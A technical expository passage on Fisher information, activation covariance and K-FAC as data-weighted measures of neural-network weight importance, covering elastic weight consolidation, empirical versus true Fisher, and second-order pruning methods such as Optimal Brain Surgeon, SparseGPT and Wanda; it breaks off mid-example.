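# Fisher information and activation covariance as data-weighted measures of parameter importance

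## How a weight's importance can depend on the data

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, which training sets so that the network's predictions fit a body of data. Some of the trained weights can be removed with hardly any effect, while changing others ruins the predictions. An importance score estimates how much the network's loss (its measured error), or the output of one of its layers, would change if a given weight were removed. Engineers use these scores for pruning, which shrinks a network by setting weights to zero. Researchers also use them to decide which weights to protect while a network learns a new task, or to find the part of a weight matrix on which some ability depends.

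Many of these scores are based on one of two statistics, Fisher information or activation covariance. To compute either one, we run the network on a sample of data and average squares and products of the values that arise inside it.

Most of the weights in a modern network are in linear layers. A linear layer takes a vector $x$ of activations from earlier in the network and multiplies it by a matrix $W$, which has one row per output and one column per input, to produce the output $s = Wx$. The network's final output assigns a probability to each possible answer. For a language model, the answers are the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual loss $L$ is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. For each input to the network, backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in networks, then gives the gradient $g = \partial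 L/\partial s$, which is how fast the loss rises as each of the layer's outputs rises.

One can judge a weight's importance without data, by its size. For directions in $W$, the counterpart of size is the singular values, which measure how large each piece is when the matrix is split into rank-one pieces. Hua, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model*, argue that using singular values treats every entry of the matrix as equally important, which is unrealistic for a trained network. A second-moment summary takes the data into account by averaging squares and products. Once it is computed, the individual inputs can be discarded, and it stays the same size however much data goes into it. Per-input analysis records which input produced which activation, gradient or output. It keeps the information that averaging loses, but its records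 grow with every input.

### The squared error of one layer

The activation covariance of a layer is

$$A = \mathbb{E}\,(x x^\top),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data. Its entry $A_{jk}$ is the average product of activations $j$ and $k$, and its diagonal holds their mean squares. (The literature says covariance although it usually does not subtract the mean.) A method that compresses a language model typically computes $A$ from a small sample of text, its calibration set.

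Now replace $W$ by $W + D$, where $D$ may be anything: a pruning, a rounding, a low-rank approximation. On one input the layer's output moves by $Dx$. The squared length of a vector equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of its product with its own transpose, so

$$\|Dx\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(D\,x x^\top D^\top).$$

$D$ is the same for every input, so averaging only touches the middle:

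$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Dx\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(D A D^\top).$$

This is exact, even when $D$ is large. The average squared error of a single linear layer depends on the inputs only through $A$, so two datasets with the same $A$ give the same error for every possible change to the layer, even if their individual inputs differ.

To remove a single weight, set the matching entry of $D$ to $-W_{ij}$ and the rest to zero. The identity shrinks to $W_{ij}^2 A_{jj}$, the squared weight times the mean square of the activation that it multiplies. A weight of 0.5 on an activation with mean square 4 scores $0.25 \times 4 = 1$. A weight of 1 on an activation with mean square 0.25 scores 0.25. Somebody pruning by size would throw out the first weight, and somebody pruning by output error would throw out the second. (The pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT both start from this error.)

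The measure here doesn't subtract the activation's mean, which matters because the mean also contributes to the output. If an activation always equals 2, deleting a weight of 0.5 on it shifts the output by 1 on every input. The activation's mean square of 4 reflects this effect, but its variance is zero.

The off-diagonal entries of $A$ matter when more than one weight is removed. Suppose both weights in the example feed the same output, and the second activation is always minus a quarter of the first, which fits the mean squares of 4 and 0.25. Removing only the weight with the larger contribution increases the error by 1. Removing both increases it by only 0.25, because their contributions partly cancel. If the second activation were instead plus a quarter of the first, removing both would increase the error by 2.25. The diagonal of $A$ is the same in both cases, so a method that stores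 only the mean squares loses information that the full matrix keeps.

If $A$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the error is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of $D$. Ranking changes by size or singular values is then correct, even without data. Judging weights by their values alone therefore assumes that the activations are uncorrelated and equally strong. Some low-rank compression methods make this assumption true by whitening, a change of coordinates that turns $A$ into the identity.

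### From a layer's output to the model's predictions

A layer's output can change a lot with little effect on the model's predictions, because later layers may barely use the part that changed. The usual measure of the effect on predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and changed probability distributions. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's, and it is zero only if the distributions are the same.

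Write $z$ for the input to the whole network, $\theta$ for all its weights in one long vector, and $p_\theta(y \mid z)$ for the probability of answer $y$. The Fisher information matrix is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid z)}\left(\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid z)\; \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid z)^\top\right).$$

To compute each gradient for the Fisher information, one feeds the model an input from the data, draws an answer at random according to the model's own probabilities, and treats that answer as correct.

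The link to KL divergence takes a few lines. Move the weights by a small $d$ and expand the new log-probability to second order:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+d}) \approx -\,d^\top \mathbb{E}(\nabla \log p_\theta) \;-\; \tfrac12\, d^\top \mathbb{E}(\nabla^2 \log p_\theta)\, d .$$

The first term is zero. Multiplying $\nabla \log p$ by $p$ gives $\nabla p$, and the probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so these gradients sum to zero. For the second term, differentiate twice: $\nabla^2 \log p$ equals $\nabla^2 p / p$ minus the outer product of $\nabla \log p$ with itself. The first part averages to zero for the same reason as before, and the second part averages to $-F$. What remains, after averaging over inputs, is

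$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top F d .$$

Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives the same expansion with a remainder of third order in $d$, and adds that swapping the two distributions leaves the second-order term unchanged. This expansion is the usual justification for treating $F$ as a measure of importance. For instance, Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, use it to argue that $F$ gives each weight an importance proportional to how much slightly perturbing that weight affects predictions.

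The Fisher approximation is reliable only for slight changes to the weights, a restriction the trace identity doesn't have. For example, a model might have two possible answers and one weight, which is the log-odds of the first answer. When the weight is zero, $F$ is 0.25. If the weight then moves by 1, the formula gives a divergence of 0.125, close to the exact value of 0.120. If it moves by 5 instead, the formula gives 3.125, but the exact value is about 1.81. Pruning sets weights to zero in one step, so how well $F$ predicts the damage depends on how large the weights were.

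### Which labels, and when F is the Hessian

Both cancellations in the derivation needed answers drawn from the model. Much of the literature nevertheless uses the empirical Fisher, which puts the dataset's own labels $y_n$ in their place:

$$\tilde F = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla \log p_\theta(y_n \mid z_n)\; \nabla \log p_\theta(y_n \mid z_n)^\top .$$

The empirical Fisher $\tilde F$ is convenient because training computes these gradients anyway, but its name is misleading. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) stress that $\tilde F$ is not a sampled estimate of $F$, since its labels come from a different distribution. Statisticians also cause confusion by using "empirical Fisher" for what machine learning calls the Fisher. Work on parameter importance often uses $\tilde F$ in place of $F$. Daheim and colleagues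 motivate their method with the KL expansion but then compute the diagonal of $\tilde F$, to which the expansion does not apply. Hua and colleagues weight matrix entries by squared gradients averaged over the training data.

How much this matters is easiest to see beside the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. At the end of training the gradient of the average loss is close to zero, so a small change $d$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 d^\top H d$. Let $f$ be the network's raw outputs, before their conversion into probabilities, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the weights. The chain rule gives

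$$H = \mathbb{E}\,(J^\top H_L J) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_k}\,\nabla^2 f_k\Big),$$

where $H_L$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to $f$. The first term is the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix. For the two most common losses, squared error and cross-entropy (the minus-log-probability loss above), $H_L$ does not depend on the label, and Martens shows that $F$ then equals the Gauss–Newton matrix exactly.

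$F$ and $H$ differ only by the second term, a prediction error times the curvature of the network function. This term vanishes if the raw outputs are linear in the weights or if the model fits every example perfectly, and Kunstner and colleagues bound the gap by a quantity that shrinks with the errors. The term also averages out to zero if the true answers follow the model's predicted probabilities, because errors on labels drawn from the model have mean zero. This last case matters most for language, where no model can predict every next word with certainty but a good one can assign roughly the right probabilities. Outside these conditions, $H$ can have negative curvature in some directions, whereas $F$ never does because it is an average of squares.

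Martens also remarks that the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix coincide for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. This is true within a single layer's block, where $f$ is piecewise linear in the weights, but not between layers. A ReLU network contains many products such as $w_2 w_1 z$, which has mixed second derivative $z$ with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$.

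The empirical Fisher $\tilde F$ has no comparable relationship to the Hessian. In a one-weight example from Martens, the model predicts a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and the only data point is 0. The loss is $\theta^2/2$ up to a constant, so its curvature is 1 everywhere, and $F = 1$. The empirical Fisher is $\theta^2$, which is zero at the optimum. Classification is similar. With two possible answers, an example whose correct label has probability $p$ contributes to $F$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$ and to $\tilde F$ in proportion to $(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.99$, the first factor is 99 times the second. If the correct label instead has probability 0.01, the first factor stays the same and the second rises to 0.98. One confidently wrong prediction therefore counts about 9,800 times as much in $\tilde F$ as one confidently correct prediction, apart from differences in $J$.

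The two matrices can differ even when the model is accurate. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to data that violated the models' assumptions. These classifiers were right at least 85 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for one whose assumptions held, but $\tilde F$ was still a poor match for $F$. They also used each matrix to steer training on small standard datasets. The resulting steps were similar on one dataset and pointed in almost opposite directions on another. They do not deny that methods built on $\tilde F$ often work, but suggest that these methods may work by adapting to gradient noise rather than to curvature. They recommend the true $F$ in virtually all cases, and drawing one label per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate of it with the same amount of computation as $\tilde F$.

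### One layer of the Fisher matrix

For a whole network $F$ is far too large to store, so people work with the block that belongs to one layer. Since $s_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $g_i x_j$, and the gradient for the whole matrix is $g x^\top$. Stack its rows into a vector and the layer's block of $F$ is

$$F_W = \mathbb{E}\,(g g^\top \otimes x x^\top),$$

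with $g$ computed from model-drawn answers. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of the matrix on its left by that entry times the whole matrix on its right. For a change $D$ to the layer this gives

$$d^\top F_W\, d = \mathbb{E}\,\big((g^\top D x)^2\big).$$

$Dx$ is the change in the layer's output, $g^\top D x$ is roughly the resulting change in the loss, and the Fisher block averages $(g^\top D x)^2$.

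A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so $F_W$ has some 280 trillion entries. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, proposed averaging the two factors separately. With the gradient covariance $G = \mathbb{E}\,(g g^\top)$, their approximation, K-FAC, is

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad d^\top F_W\, d \approx \operatorname{tr}(G D A D^\top).$$

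For the layer above, $G$ and $A$ have about 17 million entries each, and inverting the large matrix only requires inverting these two smaller ones. Martens and Grosse devised K-FAC to speed up training. (They stack columns instead of rows and so write $A \otimes G$.) *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) lists later uses, including tracing a prediction back to training examples, pruning, and merging models.

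Setting $G$ to the identity reduces the K-FAC expression to $\operatorname{tr}(D A D^\top)$, the squared output error. Using the activation covariance alone is therefore equivalent to using the K-FAC Fisher block and assuming that every output of the layer matters equally and independently to the predictions. This assumption is exactly true when the layer's output is the mean of the model's predictive distribution and that distribution is normal with unit variance. In that case $g$ is standard normal noise, $G$ is the identity, and the KL divergence is half the squared output error for a change of any size. For a layer deep inside a network, the assumption may not hold, and including $G$ partly corrects for this.

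Averaging $g$ and $x$ separately can also introduce error. *Scalable and Practical Natural Gradient for Large-Scale Deep Learning* (2020) presents the product form as an assumption that a layer's input and its output gradient are statistically independent. *Efficient Approximations of the Fisher Matrix in Neural Networks* (2022) lists this assumption alongside another, that derivatives in different layers are uncorrelated. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and $x$ and $g$ both equal 2 on half the inputs and 0 on the other half. Then $A$ and $G$ are each 2 and K-FAC gives 4, while the exact average of $g^2 x^2$ is 8. If the same values are rearranged so that $g$ is zero whenever $x$ is not, the exact average is 0, but K-FAC still gives 4. Martens and Grosse themselves call the step "a major approximation" that is unlikely to be exact under any realistic assumptions. Their evidence in its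 favour is a comparison with the exact matrix for a small digit classifier with hidden layers of 20 units, in which the approximation preserved the coarse structure.

For a language model, the computation takes one pass over text. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 models in 512-token sequences, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. They averaged the products of activations and, separately, the products of gradients over all token positions. They could then compute the curvature from these averages without the text.

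### What the averages leave open

An activation that is always 1 or −1 has a mean square of 1, and so does one that is 10 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest. A weight of 1 on either activation therefore gets the same score, which is correct for measuring average squared output error. But deleting the first weight changes the output by 1 on every input, while deleting the second changes it by 10 on 1% of inputs and leaves the rest untouched. This difference could matter a great deal if the rare input requires a fact that the model seldom needs, or contains one of the many features that a network packs into few dimensions by superposition, which works because few features are active at once.

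Merullo and colleagues describe how the loss on a single memorized example tends to be sharply curved, meaning that some small change to the weights spoils the model's recall of it. The sharp directions differ from example to example, so each looks nearly flat when the curvature is averaged over many examples, while directions that many inputs share stay prominent. This effect can be a defect or an advantage depending on the purpose of the average, and Merullo and colleagues make use of it.

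Discarding the inputs and keeping only the averages loses nothing needed to calculate the average squared error of one linear layer. We can't tell from algebra alone whether it loses information that matters for the predictions of a whole network, for rare inputs, or for abilities that the calibration text never exercised.

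## Elastic weight consolidation and the diagonal Fisher

Continual learning means training one network on several tasks in sequence, without access to the data from earlier tasks. In ordinary training, the gradient of the new task's loss carries no information about the old task, so training overwrites weights the old task depends on and performance on it drops abruptly, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which uses the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix as a summary in place of the old data.

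### Deriving the penalty

Suppose a network has learned task A, ending at weights $\theta_A$, and now has to learn task B. If we treat the weights as uncertain and apply Bayes' rule, the log-probability of the weights given both datasets is

$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal D_A, \mathcal D_B) = \log p(\mathcal D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid \mathcal D_A) + \text{constant}.$$

The term $\log p(\mathcal D_B \mid \theta)$ is minus the loss on task B, summed over its examples. All the information from task A sits in $p(\theta \mid \mathcal D_A)$, the posterior distribution after the first task, which is far too complicated to compute exactly. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian. Training on A ended at a minimum of $-\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal D_A)$, so the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around $\theta_A$ is zero, which leaves

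$$-\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal D_A) \approx \tfrac12 (\theta - \theta_A)^\top H_A\, (\theta - \theta_A) + \text{constant},$$

where $H_A$ is the Hessian at $\theta_A$.

Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, spells out the remaining steps. When the network predicts task A well, $H_A$ is roughly the number of examples $N_A$ times the Fisher matrix, plus a contribution from whatever prior one had over the weights. EWC ignores the prior, sets the off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix to zero, and replaces $N_A$ with an adjustable constant $\lambda$. Writing $F_i$ for the $i$-th diagonal entry, training on task B then minimizes

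$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_{A,i})^2 .$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with a stiffness that depends on the weight's importance. For example, take a single weight with old value 0, and let the new task's loss be $\tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. The sum is lowest at $1/(1 + \lambda F)$. If $\lambda F = 9$, the weight only moves to 0.1. If $\lambda F = 0.01$, it moves to 0.99, almost as if there were no penalty. (Measuring a weight in different units changes $F_i$ and the squared distance by opposite factors, so the penalty stays the same.)

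If $L_B$ is an average over $N_B$ examples, the derivation fixes $\lambda$ at $N_A/N_B$, which is 1 for two tasks of equal size. In practice people tune $\lambda$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues searched for a good value and used 400 in their video game experiments.

### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues built their simpler test from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each task they drew a random permutation of the pixels and applied it to every image, so all tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three such tasks in turn, with 20 passes through the data for each. With plain training, the network forgot the first task as soon as training on the second began. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. When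 the penalty on each weight was scaled by its Fisher information, the network learned the new tasks and retained the old ones. Earlier attempts on this benchmark had managed two permutations at most, whereas EWC handled a longer sequence with only a modest rise in the error rate.

They also measured how much the Fisher matrices of two tasks overlapped. When the permutation scrambled nearly the whole image, the overlap was small in the early layers, but the two tasks still relied on many of the same weights in the layers near the output. The digit labels were the same in every task, which probably made this sharing easier.

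The harder test used Atari games. Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew ten sets of ten games from 19 that a standard game-playing network could master individually. They trained a single network on each set, switching between games in random order and sometimes returning to one. They scored each game relative to human performance and capped the score at 1, for a maximum of 10 per set. The total stayed below 1 without EWC, whereas a network trained with EWC learned to play several games but did not match the total of ten separate networks. Besides the EWC penalty, the agent had a replay memory for each game, a module for recognizing which game was on, and a few game-specific parameters.

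### What the diagonal throws away

Setting the off-diagonal entries to zero means treating each weight as though it acted alone. Consider two weights with

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.99 \\ -0.99 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the Fisher matrix $F$ for two weights has diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of $-0.99$. If both weights increase by 1, the penalty $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$ for the weight change $d$ is $\tfrac12(1 + 1 - 1.98) = 0.01$. The diagonal alone gives 1, which is 100 times too large. If one weight increases by 1 and the other decreases by 1, the full penalty is 1.99, but the diagonal again gives 1. A matrix like this arises when two weights feed the same output from activations that are nearly negatives of each other. EWC would then block a nearly harmless change and penalize a harmful one only about half as much as it should.

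Such underestimates get worse with more weights. If $n$ weights always have identical gradients, with mean square 1, the full Fisher gives a penalty of $n^2/2$ for moving them all by 1, but the diagonal gives $n/2$. For a unit with 400 inputs, the diagonal could underestimate the penalty by a factor of up to 400. Tuning $\lambda$ doesn't help much, because it scales the penalty in every direction by the same factor.

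The natural repair is to use K-FAC for each layer. If $D$ is the change in the layer's weight matrix since the old task, the layer's penalty becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \operatorname{tr}(G D A D^\top).$$

The two-weight example has only one output, so $G$ is a single number. With $G = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $A$ equal to the matrix above, this formula gives the correct penalty of 0.01. For a layer with as many outputs as inputs, $G$ and $A$ together take only twice the space of the diagonal. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, cites work by Ritter, Botev and Barber as an extension of EWC that relaxes the diagonal assumption in this way. The layer-by-layer penalty still ignores correlations between layers. It is also harder to use over long sequences of tasks because, unlike diagonals, Kronecker products from different tasks generally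 don't add up to another Kronecker product.

Accounting better for correlations between weights would not fix every problem with these importance estimates. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their estimates by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise concentrated on the weights with low Fisher values did less damage than the same amount of noise spread evenly, which supports using the diagonal as a measure of importance. They then added noise only in directions that should have had no effect according to the Fisher matrix, but it did as much damage as the noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

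The missing off-diagonal entries can't explain this failure. If a weight's diagonal entry is exactly zero, its gradient was zero on every sampled input, so its off-diagonal entries are zero too. The damage must have come from the size of the noise or from game situations missing from the sample. For example, a ReLU that outputs zero on every sampled frame passes no gradient to its incoming weights, but a large enough change to those weights can switch it on.

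### Adding penalties for several tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to both earlier solutions, with one penalty centred on $\theta_A$ and another on $\theta_B$. Huszár objects that this counts task A twice. The network reached $\theta_B$ while the penalty for task A was already pulling on it, so $\theta_B$ is a compromise between the two tasks. Applying the Laplace approximation again after task B gives a single penalty, centred on $\theta_B$, with the Fisher values of both tasks added together:

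$$\frac12 \sum_i (\lambda_A F_{A,i} + \lambda_B F_{B,i})\,(\theta_i - \theta_{B,i})^2 .$$

A one-weight example shows the bias. Let the loss on task A be $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and the loss on task B be $\tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$, with $\lambda = 1$. After training on both tasks, the weight is 0.5, which also minimizes the sum of the two losses. Huszár's penalty is $(\theta - 0.5)^2$, which equals that sum up to a constant. The two separate penalties are $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta - 0.5)^2$, and their sum is lowest at 0.25, too close to the solution for task A.

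The single penalty also saves memory, because its size doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Huszár gives a version with separate penalties for revisiting old datasets, but the centres of those penalties need correcting. In the example, the corrected centre for task B is 1, where task B's own loss is lowest.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2018) defend the penalty as "empirically valid" in *Reply to Huszár*. Good empirical results would not refute Huszár's objection, because he expected that tuning $\lambda$ separately for each task could offset the bias, which might then never show up in experiments. Van de Ven's later comparison of EWC implementations uses Huszár's single-penalty version.

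### Which Fisher the penalty uses

The original paper did not say exactly how to compute $F$, and van de Ven notes that no official code accompanied it. Many later implementations use the empirical Fisher, which uses the dataset's labels, although Kunstner and colleagues have argued against it. Van de Ven reports that Chaudhry and colleagues defend it by arguing that at a good optimum the model's predicted distribution is close to the true one, so the choice of labels should matter little.

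This defence works if the model's confidence matches its accuracy on the data in question. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives one a probability of 0.99, and that answer is correct 99% of the time. The average squared gradient with respect to the log-odds is then $0.99 \times 0.01^2 + 0.01 \times 0.99^2 = 0.0099$, the same as with labels drawn from the model. But EWC computes its Fisher values on the training data after the network has fitted that data. If the answer is correct on every training example, the average with dataset labels falls to 0.0001, while the average with model-drawn labels is still 0.0099.

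In EWC, a small Fisher value means a small penalty for moving a weight while training on the new task. Suppose the weight is the log-odds of a binary label, and training on the new task moves it from 4.6 to zero, which changes the probability from 0.99 to 0.5. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions is 0.64. The quadratic approximation gives about 0.10 with the true Fisher and about 0.001 with the empirical Fisher. Drawing labels from the model therefore reduces the underestimate from a factor of about 600 to about 6. The remaining error arises because the approximation doesn't hold for a move this large.

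In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) attribute EWC's weak performance in classification to the shrinking of gradients on confidently classified examples. They reverse the sign of the network's raw outputs when computing the importance scores. On an example the network classifies correctly and confidently, the correct class then gets a probability near zero instead of near one, which produces a large gradient. This protects the weights behind confident predictions, but the scores no longer approximate the posterior curvature from which the EWC penalty was derived.

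Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, gives the empirical Fisher a justification that doesn't involve curvature. Suppose the goal is to keep the loss on each old example unchanged. To first order, a weight change $d$ changes the loss on example $n$ by $g_n^\top d$, where $g_n$ here is the gradient with respect to all the weights. The average of these squared changes over the old examples is $d^\top \tilde F d$, where $\tilde F$ is the empirical Fisher. The drawback is again that the examples the network fits worst dominate the average.

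Wiest demonstrated the effect by training a small classifier on 512 points with 5% of the labels flipped. Averaged over 20 runs, the mislabelled points accounted for 78% of the trace of the empirical Fisher. Wiest's correction divides each example's contribution by the squared length of its gradient at the network's output plus a small constant, which reduced the mislabelled points' share to about 5%.

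On larger problems, the benefit of these corrections varies. In Wiest's tests on ImageNet-R, an image classification benchmark, average accuracy after the whole sequence was 29% with no protection, 60% with EWC, 57% with Liu and Chang's sign reversal and 63% with Wiest's correction. On an image segmentation benchmark, plain EWC hardly helped. Its overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.095, compared with 0.092 for no protection, 0.31 for the sign reversal and 0.47 for Wiest's correction. On a sequence of language tasks, all three methods scored between 0.59 and 0.60, against 0.58 for no protection. These figures are for each method's best configuration. When Wiest chose the settings on separate validation data, the correction beat EWC on ImageNet-R by 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1), and there was no clear difference on the language tasks.

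Van de Ven compared five ways of computing the Fisher diagonal on two small image datasets, each split into five tasks of two classes. The network had a separate output layer for each task and knew which task it was facing, which makes the problem easier. The table gives the average final accuracy over 30 runs, using the best $\lambda$ for each way of computing the diagonal.

| Fisher computation | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
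|---|---|---|
| Exact average over all possible labels | 99.12% | 84.91% |
| The same, on 500 examples only | 98.93% | 84.57% |
| One label drawn from the model | 99.12% | 83.77% |
| Dataset labels (empirical Fisher) | 99.12% | 83.28% |
| Dataset labels, gradients combined in batches of 128 before squaring | 99.11% | 83.38% |
| No EWC | 85.41% | 69.53% |

Every version of EWC gains about 14 points on both datasets. Van de Ven recommends computing the Fisher exactly, on fewer examples if necessary, but there is only modest evidence that this improves the best achievable accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the exact Fisher beats the empirical Fisher by 1.6 points, with standard errors of 0.65 and 0.77 points for the two accuracies. If the runs are independent, the gap is about 1.6 times its standard error.

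The choice has a much larger effect on which $\lambda$ works. Van de Ven found that the batched variant needed a $\lambda$ several orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. This is partly because averaging 128 independent gradients with mean zero before squaring gives a result that is on average 128 times smaller than the average of their squares. Two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, square combined gradients like this, so copying $\lambda$ from a paper that used a different computation can make the penalty far too weak or too strong.

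Other recent work also finds EWC to be a useful baseline with clear limits. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated EWC on permuted and rotated digits in a paper that shares the original's title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting and slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. The review *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring* cites a broad comparison in which penalties like EWC's broke down as the tasks became less alike. Liu and Chang acknowledge that methods that replay stored examples typically do better than methods that store none.

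### Merging models and removing behaviour

Researchers have also used the Fisher diagonal to combine existing models. In Fisher-weighted merging, which Daheim and colleagues credit to Matena and Raffel, each weight of the merged model is an average of the original models' weights, and the model with the higher Fisher value for that weight counts for more. Daheim and colleagues adapted the idea to remove unwanted behaviour. They trained a copy of a dialogue model on made-up answers and subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original, most strongly where the copy's Fisher values were high relative to the original's. This made the model's answers more faithful to its source documents but slightly worse on other measures.

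## Wanda and SparseGPT, which prune weights by their input activations

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes a change in a weight $w_i$ by $\tfrac12 F_i$ times the square of the change. Pruning the weight changes it by $-w_i$, so the same expression gives a pruning score, $\tfrac12 F_i w_i^2$. *Optimal Brain Damage*, by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, derived this kind of score around 1990, long before EWC, for networks with a few thousand weights. It used the Hessian instead of the Fisher matrix. SparseGPT and Wanda, two widely used methods for pruning large language models, apply this early work to one layer at a time.

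### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Let $w$ be the weights of a trained network and $H$ the Hessian of its loss. Le Cun and colleagues start from the same expansion as EWC: with the gradient close to zero, changing the weights by $d$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 d^\top H d$. They use this formula even for deletions, although it leaves out the higher-order terms. They also ignore the off-diagonal entries of $H$, so that deleting several weights costs the sum of their separate costs. Deleting weight $i$ then costs

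$$\tfrac12 H_{ii}\, w_i^2 .$$

A backward pass similar to ordinary backpropagation computes every $H_{ii}$ with about as much computation as one gradient requires. Le Cun and colleagues tried the score on a digit-recognition network with 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting weights in order of score raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size. The predicted increase matched the real one for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that the prediction was too low, which they attributed to the neglected cross terms and higher-order terms. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the weights and the error hardly changed.

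The score needs both of its factors. In *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026) pruned two small image classifiers on two datasets each. Scores that combined a weight's size with its Fisher information beat either factor alone in all four cases. Fisher information alone did worse than size alone in three of them, because it keeps sensitive weights even when they are almost zero.

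Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected to the diagonal approximation. In every problem they examined, the Hessian was far from diagonal. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the whole matrix and lets the other weights move to make up for the deleted one. To delete weight $q$, it looks for the $d$ that minimizes $\tfrac12 d^\top H d$ subject to $d_q = -w_q$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, the function to minimize is

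$$\tfrac12\, d^\top H d + \mu\,(d_q + w_q).$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $d = -\mu H^{-1} e_q$, where $e_q$ has a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. The constraint then fixes $\mu = w_q / [H^{-1}]_{qq}$, so the best change and its cost are

$$d = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\, H^{-1} e_q, \qquad \tfrac12\, d^\top H d = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}} .$$

If $H$ is diagonal, $[H^{-1}]_{qq} = 1/H_{qq}$, so the other weights don't change and the increase in error is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage. Otherwise the increase is the same or smaller, because leaving the other weights unchanged is still an option.

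Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network to compute the exclusive-or of two inputs, then used size, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon to choose a weight to delete. Each method selected a different weight. After deleting the weight selected by size or by Optimal Brain Damage, retraining could not bring the error back to zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon reached zero error without retraining. On three larger logic benchmarks, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy.

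### The same formulas for one layer

A Hessian for a billion weights would have $10^{18}$ entries, and Optimal Brain Surgeon needs its inverse. SparseGPT and Wanda avoid this by replacing the network's loss with the average squared error of a single layer's output. If $d_i$ is the $i$-th row of the change $D$, written as a column, that error is

$$\operatorname{tr}(D A D^\top) = \sum_i d_i^\top A\, d_i .$$

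Each row has its own quadratic error, with Hessian $2A$, and this Hessian is the same for every row. The gradient is exactly zero at $D = 0$, and there are no higher-order terms. Of the approximations in Optimal Brain Damage, only the neglect of the off-diagonal entries remains. Putting $2A$ in place of $H$ gives the cost of deleting $W_{ij}$:

$$\text{without adjustment: } W_{ij}^2 A_{jj}, \qquad \text{with adjustment: } \frac{W_{ij}^2}{[A^{-1}]_{jj}} .$$

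Both formulas are exact for deleting one weight. They can differ a lot when inputs are correlated. Take an output $x_1 - x_2$, where the two inputs have mean zero, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The weights are 1 and $-1$, and

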